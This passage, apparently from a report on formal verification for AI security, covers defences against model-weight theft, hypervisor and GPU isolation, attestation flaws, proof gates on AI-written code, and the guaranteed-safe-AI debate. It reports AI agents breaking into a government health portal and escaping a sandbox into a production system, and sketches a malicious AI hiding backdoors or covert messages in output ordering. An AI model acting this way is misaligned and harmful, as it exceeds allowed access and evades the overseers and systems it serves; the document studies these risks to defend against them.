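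RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives proofs a larger role, proposing data centres that run trained models at SL5 and use formally verified protocols for communication between separated parts of the system. They would also use data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The design has as few features as possible, which should make the proofs easier. However, the software would be fixed and outside connections limited, so RAND recommends these centres mainly for national security and emergency response. It considers existing technology sufficient to build one, but recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step.

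### Access to the weights and the network boundary

An attacker can try to get in at several layers. A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls a device. A hardware root of trust is a small part of a chip that checks the firmware and reports what the chip is running.

| Layer | Property to prove | What the proof would leave out |
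|---|---|---|
| Access control for weights | Only authorised people and programs can read the weights | Authorised staff who steal them or fall for a trick |
| Remote login and network boundary | Nobody gets in without valid credentials, and data leaves only under stated rules | Stolen credentials, and connections that bypass the boundary |
| Hypervisor and sandbox | A program inside can affect the outside only through permitted channels | GPUs and their drivers, and leaks through timing |
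| Training and inference software | The compiled program does the computation that its developers wrote | What the AI model has learned |
| Firmware and root of trust | The chip runs only approved firmware and reports correctly what it is running | Physical tampering and sabotage during manufacture |

Amazon's access-control language Cedar comes with proofs about how it evaluates rules, but the rules themselves may be bad. Suppose a laboratory requires two people to approve any copy of the model weights, yet lets its backup service copy everything. An employee who can choose where the backups go can then take the weights without a second person's approval. An automated solver can find this route if the formal model includes the backup settings. No proof will stop two authorised people from colluding. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of staff vetting, but are unsure whether private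 companies can vet people well enough without government help.

At the network boundary, engineers have verified many of the encryption routines that remote login depends on, but a complete verified SSH server is still a goal of ARIA's funding call. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* also suggests verified components that operators could add to the boundary of an existing network.

Outgoing traffic is harder to specify. A server that answers questions with an AI model cannot meet the first section's exact definition of confidentiality if the weights are the secret, because different weights give different answers. The laboratory needs a weaker property that lets out only a limited amount of information.

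### A cap on outgoing data

One such property is a cap on the rate at which data leaves. As an illustration, suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB and the only way out is a verified gateway that sends at most 1 MB per second. Copying the weights would take

> 10^12 bytes / 10^6 bytes per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could carry the same data in about 13 minutes. The cap gives the laboratory more than a week to notice a theft, though it doesn't make theft impossible.

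The theorem about the gateway could be

> for every start time s and every duration of T seconds:
> bytes sent between s and s + T ≤ 1,000,000 × T + B

where B is a small allowance for bursts. The proof must cover malformed packets, error messages and every state that the gateway can reach, however long it runs. Suppose the gateway adds up all the bytes it has sent since it started, and sends another packet only if the total is at most 1,000,000 times the number of seconds elapsed. If the programmer stores the total as a 32-bit number, it can never exceed 4,294,967,295. After 4,295 seconds, or about 72 minutes, the allowance is larger than that, so the check always succeeds and the cap is gone. An hour-long test would miss this bug, whereas an attempt to prove the theorem would fail.

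The proof must also show that an attacker can't change the clock or the limit, and that a restart doesn't reset the total without also resetting the elapsed time. It must cover the compiled program and any other software on the gateway that can use the network card.

Even then, the theorem covers only one gateway. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out that devices monitoring traffic to and from AI chips must intercept all or almost all communication to be effective. The same is true of a cap, since an attacker could avoid the gateway by using a forgotten maintenance network or by having an employee carry out a disk. If the laboratory has ten gateways, each with the same cap, an attacker who uses them all needs only 28 hours.

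The attacker can also shrink the file by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model somewhat worse but reduces 1 TB to 250 GB, which would take 2.9 days to send. The timing of packets can carry information that isn't included in a byte count, but usually not much. For example, sending or withholding a packet every millisecond conveys 1,000 bits (125 bytes) a second, or about 0.01% of the cap.

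Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, which leaves less software to verify. They note that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. A laboratory can reduce those outputs by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before sending an answer.

A bandwidth cap does not protect small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the techniques behind a model. At 1 MB per second, a 100 KB description of one would leave in a tenth of a second. A cap also does little to stop an agent from attacking other systems, because an attack may need only a few hundred bytes.

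### Hypervisors, sandboxes and GPUs

Many sandboxes are virtual machines, so they are only as secure as the hypervisor that runs them. The fourth section listed two hypervisors, Firecracker and KVM, among its candidates for verification. seL4 already has isolation proofs, but they apply only when it runs on a single processor core, and AI servers have many cores. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes this limit to a lack of good frameworks for reasoning about programs that run at the same time.

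*Guillotine* (2025) proposes a new type of hypervisor for powerful AI models. Ordinary hypervisors already have to withstand hostile programs, but an advanced AI might study the hypervisor and the hardware beneath it for weaknesses that no human attacker has found. The proposal therefore adds new isolation mechanisms to familiar ones. The paper presents a design but no finished, verified system.

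A proof about a hypervisor usually leaves out the GPU, even though the GPU holds the unencrypted weights while it computes. GPU drivers are large programs with extensive privileges, and the GPU can often read and write the computer's main memory directly. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the main processor to isolate GPU memory and to check code. Commercial security models for these chips also exclude physical attacks. The SL5 draft calls for chips that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the rest of the computer.

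It also warns about attacks that combine permitted operations. Suppose a GPU accepts two signed programs. One copies data between any two places in the GPU's memory, and the other sends the contents of a results buffer to the main processor. Neither program alone sends out the model's weights, but an attacker who controls the main processor can copy part of the weights into the results buffer, send it, and repeat. Proving that each program is harmless on its own therefore doesn't rule out this attack.

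The proof has to cover every sequence of permitted operations. A suitable invariant is that the results buffer only ever contains the output of an approved computation. The copying program can violate this, so the proof would fail and reveal the problem. One remedy is to combine the steps of a computation into a single program (a fused kernel) so that the main processor can't rearrange them.

### The Medicare breach

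In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

In an internal test, OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Then, without an account or password, it made the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

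A verified sandbox would probably not have stopped this. The agent needed web access for its task, and it seems to have attacked the portal through that access rather than by escaping the sandbox. Even a hypervisor with a perfect proof would have passed on its requests as intended. A data cap wouldn't have helped, and a list of approved websites might well have included the portal, since it publishes the kind of statistics the agent was looking for. OpenAI could have given the agent saved copies of web pages instead of live access, and a verified gateway could have enforced that restriction. But someone would first have had to choose the restriction and accept that the agent could find less information.

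A verified portal could have stopped the attack. Its specification could require that a public request return only published statistics and never create or change a file. The agent created a file, so a proof covering the running server would have ruled out what it did, whatever technique it used. This specification is short and does not require formalising the statistics. But a statistics website without patients' records would be low on most lists of software to verify. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the incident may have affected three other government systems, and a proof about the Medicare portal would not have protected them.

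ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that in July, OpenAI agents broke out of a sandboxed test environment and into a production system at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A verified sandbox could have prevented this if the agents escaped through a bug in the sandbox, but not if they used a permission that someone had given them.

Monitoring was also weak in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team documented the breach almost two months later, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and the Australian government learned of it only when OpenAI emailed it in September. Even with verified components, a laboratory needs to watch for harmful actions that its rules allow.

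### Training and inference software

Training software adjusts a model's weights, and inference software uses them to answer requests. Inference software needs the same protection as any other program that reads untrusted input, including memory safety and a guarantee that one user's data never reaches another user. Both kinds of software also need the developers' code to be translated correctly into the instructions that run on the chip. A translation error usually makes the model less accurate rather than exposing its weights, so verifying the translation matters more for reliability and resistance to sabotage than for preventing theft.

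Amazon is working on this translation for Trainium, an AI chip that Anthropic and other companies use. SoS-VO's *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes about 200,000 lines of Lean, including a formal model of the chip's instructions, a simulator and an assembler, which turns readable instructions into the chip's binary format. A tool generates the descriptions of hundreds of instructions from the hardware team's files, so the formal model can keep up with changes to the chip. Some of these tools are used in production, but they do not yet form a verified compiler. Amazon's long-term goal is a proof like CompCert's for every step of the translation.

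Compilers for AI software contain bugs that such proofs could rule out. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) used AI to look for cases where these compilers produce wrong code. Days after publication, Lebar estimated that a newer Claude model had cut the cost of finding each medium- or high-severity bug to about a fifth, though the estimate was very uncertain.

Training a neural network depends on gradients, which indicate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. *Verified Deep Learning with Lean 4* contains machine-checked proofs that the gradient formulas are correct for many common parts of a network, including self-attention, which language models use. These proofs concern exact derivatives, so they don't bound the errors a GPU introduces by rounding numbers in a real training run.

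Engineers usually build a neural network in one program and export it to another format for verification, but the exported version may not behave exactly like the original. *TorchLean* (2026) addresses this mismatch, which resembles those in the fifth section, by using one set of Lean definitions both to run the network and to verify it. Its developers tested it on image-style classifiers, scientific models and a controller, but not on a large language model.

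### Attestation and the Caliptra flaw

A proof about inference software is useful only if the server runs that software. Attestation provides evidence that it does. A chip computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the code it loads and signs the digest with a key that software cannot extract. Another computer can check the signature and compare the digest with the approved version's digest before it sends any secrets.

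Anthropic describes how attestation could help protect model weights and users' data. Both would stay encrypted until they reached a server that had proved what code it was running. Irregular, which worked with Anthropic on the design, explains that the server would process the unencrypted weights in a protected environment that the rest of the computer can't read. Attestation doesn't show that the approved code is free of bugs, so a laboratory would also need a proof that the code keeps the weights secret.

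Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip makers can build into data-centre chips. The CHIPS Alliance specification requires it to store measurements of the code and settings that the chip starts with, and to report them in signed attestations. Caliptra is an obvious candidate for verification because every layer above it relies on these reports.

In December 2026, Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's AI code review had found a flaw in Caliptra's update process that could let it run unverified firmware. The developers had already patched it. The description best matches OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)*. In simplified form, the update worked like this:

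```
check the firmware at address a
copy the firmware at address a into Caliptra's own memory
run the copy
```

Another processor on the chip supplied the address, and Caliptra didn't check that it was in the memory set aside for updates. An attacker who already controlled that processor could supply an address in memory that the processor could still change. The attacker would put approved firmware there, wait for Caliptra to check it, and replace it before Caliptra copied it. Caliptra would then run the attacker's firmware while its attestations still reported the digest of the approved version.

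Whether a proof would have prevented this depends on the formal model. The theorem should be that the firmware Caliptra runs is the firmware it checked and reported. If memory in the formal model changes only when Caliptra writes to it, the checked bytes and the copied bytes are always the same, and the proof succeeds despite the flaw. If the formal model lets the other processor write to any memory that the hardware doesn't protect, the theorem is false and can't be proved. Engineers could then fix the code by rejecting unsafe addresses, or copying the firmware first and checking the copy.

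Attempting a simpler proof would have caught another Caliptra flaw. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5818* describes code that misread a function's result, which let an attacker skip the check on new firmware for another processor on the chip. The proof would have to show that new firmware starts only if its check succeeded, which is false for this code even if nothing else on the chip interferes.

NCC Group's *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) reviewed an early version of Caliptra that predates those listed as affected by these flaws. Rerunning a proof after each change would have had a better chance of catching them than a single review. But it would not protect against someone who altered the chip during manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a person could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

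### What laboratories can use now

By late 2026, laboratories could use several verified components from general software, including encryption routines and the seL4 kernel, but there is little public evidence that any had combined such components into a verified system for protecting weights or containing agents. The most ambitious designs were still proposals. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* had called for a US national effort to reach SL5, and the Trainium compiler proofs were unfinished.

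ARIA's funding call lists the infrastructure for training, testing and running AI models as a possible target for verification. In every eight-week cycle, an independent red team will attack what the funded teams produce, which should reveal whether attackers can get around the proofs.

An outgoing gateway is a more promising first project for a laboratory than a GPU driver. A gateway can be small and change rarely, and its main rule fits on one line. The laboratory can also put one in front of its existing machines without waiting for chip makers to change their designs. The laboratory still has to find and close every other route by which data could leave the building, which requires an inventory of cables, devices and people.

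## Requiring proofs of AI-written code, and what cannot be proved about the AI

A verified gateway can limit what leaves an AI company's building, but people also want to run the programs that AI models write. If nobody can be sure that a model is trustworthy, its users can require a proof with every program. A deterministic checker, which always gives the same result on the same input, then accepts or rejects the program regardless of the AI's motives.

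Secure program synthesis means producing such a package automatically. The package has three parts: a program S, a specification φ of what it would mean for S to be secure, and a proof P that S meets φ. Logicians write this as

> P ⊢ (S ⊨ φ)

or, in words, "P proves that S satisfies φ". An untrusted AI may write S and P and even draft φ, but people have to approve φ, as with any proof from an untrusted source.

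### Proof-carrying code

The idea of requiring proofs about untrusted code predates AI coding. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code as a way to run programs from untrusted sources. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer derives a logical statement from the program itself which, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. It then checks that the proof establishes this statement. If someone alters the program in transit, the computer derives a different statement and the proof normally fails. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

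Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The filters could run inside an operating system kernel without the constant memory checks that untrusted code would otherwise need. The supplier did the hard work of finding the proof, and the recipient only had to check it. For a long time the method was practical mainly for simple properties such as memory safety, but AI agents can now prove much stronger ones, which has revived interest in it.

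### A gate for a customer database

Suppose an online shop asks an AI for a function find(db, u, q), which searches the database db for customer u's orders containing the text q. The shop's main worry is that one customer will see another's orders, so it approves this specification:

> for every db, u and q, every record r in find(db, u, q)
> is in db and has owner(r) = u

The AI submits the following:

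```
find(db, u, q) = all records r in db where
    owner(r) = u and title(r) contains q or note(r) contains q
```

Most programming languages apply *and* before *or*, so this function returns every record whose note contains q, whoever owns it. If Bob's order has the note "gift" and Alice searches for "gift", she sees Bob's order. To complete the proof, the AI would have to show that Alice owns every record whose note contains "gift". That is false, so the gate rejects the function. Brackets around the two text conditions fix the function, and the proof is then easy because every record returned has passed the test owner(r) = u.

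Suppose the AI is malicious and adds a back door that returns the whole database when q is one particular string of 20 letters. There are about 2 × 10^28 such strings, so a fuzz test that guesses at random would practically never find the right one. The proof has to cover every q, so it fails. The AI could then get the code accepted only by making the checker accept an invalid proof.

The gate still accepts a function that always returns nothing. The shop can prevent this by also requiring the result to include every purchase of u's that matches the search. But neither rule fixes the sequence of the results, so a malicious function can use it to send a message. Ten purchases can be listed in 10! = 3,628,800 different sequences, enough to encode any six-digit number, such as a login code stored with Bob's account. An accomplice who logs in as Alice could read the code from the sequence in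 which her own purchases are listed.

The shop can block this by requiring the function to list each matching record once, sorted by order number, so that each search has exactly one correct answer. Ammann points out in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that, in general, if a proof shows a solution to be unique, an AI can convey at most one bit by proposing it, since it can only give the solution or decline. The shop's rule, however, fixes only the function's output. Many programs give the same output, and one of them might take slightly longer when Bob's code begins with a 7.

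The theorem also takes the customer number u as given. If the shop's web page reads this number from the web address, Alice can change it to Bob's, and the verified function will still satisfy the theorem when it returns Bob's orders to her. Attackers often exploit this flaw, known as an insecure direct object reference. To prevent it, the shop must extend the specification to the code that identifies the customer.

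### Pure functions and actions

The search function is pure, meaning that its result depends only on its inputs and that it changes nothing else, so its specification only has to relate inputs to outputs. Code that acts on the outside world is harder to specify.

Suppose the AI writes code to issue refunds, and the shop wants a proof that no customer gets the same refund twice. The code sends a request to a payment company, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. If the code tries again, the customer may be paid twice, and if it doesn't, the customer may get nothing. The right choice depends on how the payment company treats repeated requests, so the proof needs a formal model of the company's server, or at least an assumption about it.

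The shop can reduce the problem by asking the AI for a pure function that takes a list of orders and returns a list of proposed refunds. The gate can require a proof that no order appears twice in the returned list and that no refund exceeds the price paid. A short program that people have examined carefully then makes the payments and handles dropped connections.

This helps less with an agent that acts freely on the internet. In a debate about these proposals, one programmer imagined software whose requests all look harmless but together trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server. An agent could prove that it sends only permitted types of request, but to prove that the requests do no harm, it would need a formal model of every server they might reach, including undiscovered bugs.

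Some advocates would still confine a powerful AI so that it could affect the world only through code it had proved to meet an approved specification. They accept that a sufficiently capable AI could probably escape through side channels. They are betting that AI systems will become far better than people at writing proofs before they become capable enough to escape.

### Compact Proofs

A proof gate treats the AI model as a black box. Proving something about the model itself is much harder, because a model consists mostly of learned weights. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. He adds that proofs which treat computer arithmetic as exact give no useful information about real models. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216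 equals 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to prove properties of transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. For each one, they wanted to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64^4 (about 17 million) inputs.

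Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but each extra number in the list multiplies the inputs by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs. From the structure that all networks of this type share, they proved that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on related inputs with four. They then only had to check the simple inputs. To shorten the proofs further, they used what they had learned about how the trained networks did the task. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies whatever has the most weight. Shorter proofs established less:

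| Method | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for parts that vary together | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how much a bound loosens when it is computed from the worst case of each part of a network separately. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 in one case and 10 and 0 in the other. The score is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives a lower bound of 0.

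Some formal methods specialists now count Compact Proofs as a negative result. The computation needed to check the simple inputs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (the number of different symbols the network accepts), and the computation for the more efficient proofs still grows with its square. The task was a toy one, and nobody expects such proofs to be feasible for the largest language models.

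The weakness of the bounds may be a bigger obstacle than the computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000, typical of a large language model, checking the simple inputs would take about 4 billion times as many operations. A modern AI chip could still do that for one simple layer. But large models have many layers, and errors can build up from one to the next. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses a bound of this form:

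> error after a layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.001, the bound is about 1 after 10 layers and more than a million after 30. The real errors may largely cancel out, but unless someone can explain why, a proof has to use the worst-case bound.

People had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a way to generate them from a second network, trained to describe the model's internal activity as a set of recognisable features. The resulting bounds are still uninformative for a whole model, and the paper calls the procedure "not yet practically applicable to large models".

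Other researchers have proved narrower results about transformers. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) prove that certain texts "overwhelm" a one-layer transformer, so that its output stays the same whatever text a user adds, up to a fixed length. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) extend findings about a transformer's attention from a single input to small variations of that input.

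In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) worked with real language models, including GPT-2, but one layer at a time. Researchers often interpret a layer by training a simpler stand-in for it, whose active features have readable labels. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how far the stand-in can differ from the layer when someone replaces words with synonyms. Training a stand-in for one GPT-2 layer with verification in mind cut the proved limit by about 90%. Even so, of the 20 most active features for a sentence, they could guarantee for only two or three that the feature would stay in the top 20. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings, so part of the instability comes from the model.

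A safety auditor can use such results to judge an interpretation of a model, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also presents Compact Proofs as a way to grade explanations of a model. None of these proofs shows that a model is honest or harmless, and nobody has an adequate formal specification of either property.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Another proposal extends these checks from software to the physical world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of sufficiently risky AI systems should have to show that those systems are safe, as operators of critical infrastructure do. Their approach uses a world model to describe what would happen as a result of each output from the AI, and a safety specification to describe which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks each output against both before it can take effect.

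Suppose an AI controls a chemical tank that must never exceed 100°C. According to the world model, the tank can warm by at most 5°C in a minute, whatever the AI does. A simple backup controller can always cool it, but the temperature may rise another 3°C before it starts to fall. The gate checks the tank every minute and switches to the backup if the temperature is above 92°C. If the temperature is 92°C or less at one check, it is at most 97°C at the next, and if the backup then takes over, it peaks at 100°C or less. The verifier can confirm this without any information about the AI's plans.

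Ammann stresses that the world model only has to give limits that are always right, not predict the exact temperature. But if the pump is broken or an unexpected reaction heats the tank by 15°C in a minute, the tank overheats even though the proof is still valid. Ammann therefore recommends monitoring the real system and switching to the backup whenever it departs from the model. Monitoring can reveal that the world model, on which the guarantee depends, is wrong, though it may do so too late. One reply to the essay therefore goes too far in objecting that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

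### The objections and Omohundro's replies

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but no proof covered the landing itself. In one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%.

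Biology is much harder to model than a landing. A common example in the debate is a machine that makes DNA to order, which someone could use to produce a dangerous virus. Dickson argues that predicting exactly what a new virus does would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Dickson also doubts that researchers could collect the data to start such a simulation, since mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes.

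Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality, and he would rather people spent that time analysing the threats directly.

Steve Omohundro co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and, with Max Tegmark, an earlier proposal that both critics attack. He agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the weights of large transformers are unlikely to be practical, which is why both proposals put a gate between the AI and the world. He also says that a biosafety board could keep a list of approved DNA sequences, so nobody needs a formal theory of which DNA is harmful. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences carrying the board's digital signature, and it would erase the keys it needs to work if someone tampered with it.

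This answers the DNA example well, but it replaces an ambitious claim with a smaller one. The proof only has to show that the machine's software checks signatures, which is ordinary software verification. The board still has to decide, without a proof, what is dangerous. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine is the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but acknowledges that it works only if people can trust the hardware.

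Omohundro replies more generally that engineers already deal with a complicated world by building bridges from tested rules and tables of material properties, and the bridges last for decades. An AI could prove that its design follows the same rules. A critic answered that these rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that followed every rule and still failed. Omohundro concedes that today's rules would not withstand powerful adversaries and wants proofs that cover everything an attacker of a specified type could do. Engineers can often list what an attacker can do to software, but for a bridge or a human body they would need the complete physical models that Dickson considers out of reach.

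Omohundro also cites Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any property that follows from a set of axioms has a proof. He concludes that every safe system has a proof of its safety. But the theorem doesn't show that the axioms describe the real system. In the tank example, they might describe a working pump when the real one is broken.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but to help with models of the physical world only when it was too late. AI has since become very good at proofs, and AI agents have written formal models of processors and parts of Linux. But the agents could work from manuals and source code, which don't exist for human biology. So the progress since 2024 greatly strengthens the case for gates on software but does little to answer Dickson's objection about biology.

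Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes the hope that people could use verified tools instead of generally capable AI. He expects such tools to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. They would also be easy to turn into agents, since anyone could repeatedly ask a tool for the best next action and carry it out. Omohundro replies that he doesn't want to abolish machine learning, and that a powerful AI without goals of its own could accept precisely stated problems and return solutions with proofs. This would work for designing a circuit, but many requests that people make of AI, such as for advice on a difficult letter, can't be stated formally.

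### Where the two sides agree

Besides working on the technology for guaranteed safe AI, the Safeguarded AI programme run by Britain's ARIA originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gates. By May 2026 the agency considered timely international agreement less likely. It had also moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for formal modelling and proof. ARIA (2025) explained that it made this change because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the abilities it had planned to develop. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, and ARIA hopes to extend it later to systems such as energy grids.

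The critics support much of this narrower programme. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying code, particularly as AI systems begin to run power plants and water treatment works. Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to develop verified software, but says this is no substitute for work on AI safety. Ammann agrees that guaranteed safe AI does not solve alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend) and considers the approach unsuitable for making chatbots safe.

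Alignment also affects how well a proof gate works. ARIA notes that how much AI agents can help it still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A gate can reject a bad program, but it can't make an AI look hard for a good one, or make it point out that the shop has forgotten to protect its login page.

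## Whether software verification matters more for AI risk than mathematical theorem proving

AI provers became known for their work in mathematics. Metz reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's technology took less than a week to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Companies are now applying similar techniques to software. Some researchers think that people worried about AI should work on software directly rather than wait for mathematical provers to become useful for software.

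They argue that verified software reduces AI risk more directly than proved theorems do, and that progress in mathematics won't by itself deliver verified software. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. In that case, verified software would still reduce the risk, but nobody would need to develop provers specifically for software.

### From a proof to a smaller risk

Suppose a water company's server uses an old library to read files from outside. A malformed file can make the library overwrite memory, and an attacker uses an AI model to find this bug and take over the server. A proof that the library never writes outside its own memory would prevent the takeover, provided the company installs the verified version and the attacker has no equally easy way in. Galois reports that attackers used Claude and GPT models in an attempted intrusion into water infrastructure serving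 the Monterrey area, where more than five million people live. The same reasoning about proofs applies to a thief trying to copy a model's weights or an agent that finds a bug in its sandbox.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not make that server safer. A theorem reduces AI risk directly only if it is about AI systems, its assumptions are true of real systems, and developers act on it. Alignment theory tries to produce such theorems. A simple one concerns an AI that can either act by itself or leave the decision to its user.

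Suppose the AI is considering an action that is worth either +10 or −20 to the user, with equal probability. Acting gives −5 on average, and doing nothing gives 0. If the AI asks a user who knows the value, the user allows the good action and blocks the bad one, for an average of 5. In general, if u is the value of the action,

> average of max(u, 0) ≥ max(average of u, 0)

because max(u, 0) is never smaller than u or 0. So an AI whose only goal is the user's benefit never does worse by deferring to a user who knows what is best, as long as asking costs nothing.

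The proof takes one line and needs no prover. The difficulty is in the assumptions, because nobody can yet check that a trained neural network has the user's benefit as its goal, and users make mistakes. If the user judges the action wrongly with probability p, the average falls to 5 − 15p, so asking is worse than doing nothing once p is above one third. Theory is useful here because it identifies which assumptions matter and how far they can fail.

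This is also the best argument against the first claim. If the main danger is that AI systems will have harmful goals, verified servers only limit the damage, whereas a good theory of alignment might prevent it. AI mathematicians could speed up work on such a theory. But they would need the right questions, and researchers have found it very hard to formally define a safe AI.

A more common defence of mathematics is that it trains provers. It offers many precise problems, and Lean can check each proof an AI attempts. Metz describes how AI systems learn to write better Lean by trial and error. Galois credits recent progress in mathematical reasoning with making software verification practical on a large scale. If this is right, work on mathematics is valuable for safety, but most of that value comes from using the provers on software.

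### When mathematics weakens verified code

Mathematics does affect security directly through cryptography, where progress can do harm as well as good. Proofs that a cryptographic system is secure generally assume that some mathematical problem is hard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that for RSA this problem is factoring, since multiplying two primes is easy but finding the primes from their product is very difficult.

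A toy version of an RSA signature uses the number 33, a public exponent of 3 and a secret exponent of 7. To sign the number 4, the owner computes 4^7 and takes the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. Anyone can check the signature by computing 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. But anyone who knows that 33 = 3 × 11 can find the secret exponent. It is 7 because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Real keys are safe only because their numbers are too large to factor.

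A functional correctness proof shows that RSA code computes these remainders correctly. If someone discovered a fast way to factor large numbers, the proof would still be valid, but attackers could forge signatures.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published two results about RSA keys of 1,024 bits, an old size that some systems still use. The first concerns forging a signature without factoring. In the toy system, the signature on 2 is 29 and the signature on 4 is 16. Their product is 464, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. That remainder is a valid signature on 8, because 2^3 = 8. An attacker who can get signatures on chosen numbers can therefore produce a signature that the owner never made.

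Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, and the French institute Inria had developed a far more elaborate attack of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that it cuts the estimated work for a 1,024-bit key from 2^80 operations to 2^65, a factor of about 33,000. DeepMind's agents then repeated the attack on the same key. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, says that the agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and forged a signature using 391 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year), compared with 1,380 in the earlier experiment. The computation took 3.2 days on as many as 300,000 cores, while the earlier one took five months. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation rather than new mathematics.

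The attack needs about four billion signatures on numbers that the attacker chooses, and DeepMind's agents got theirs from a software simulation of a signing device. Proving that a real device computes signatures correctly would not stop the attack, because it relies on correct signatures. The remedy is a stricter specification that requires the device to accept only whole messages and compute their digests itself. The attacker then can't choose the numbers the device signs, and Antipov notes that the attack doesn't apply in that case.

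DeepMind's second result is a method for factoring many keys together. The preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key, after which each key takes about a thirtieth of the usual amount. Breaking 300 keys would therefore take as much computation as breaking 11 separately. This is a theoretical estimate, since nobody has implemented the method yet. Neither result threatens current practice much. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure, and US guidance has long ruled out making new signatures with 1,024-bit keys.

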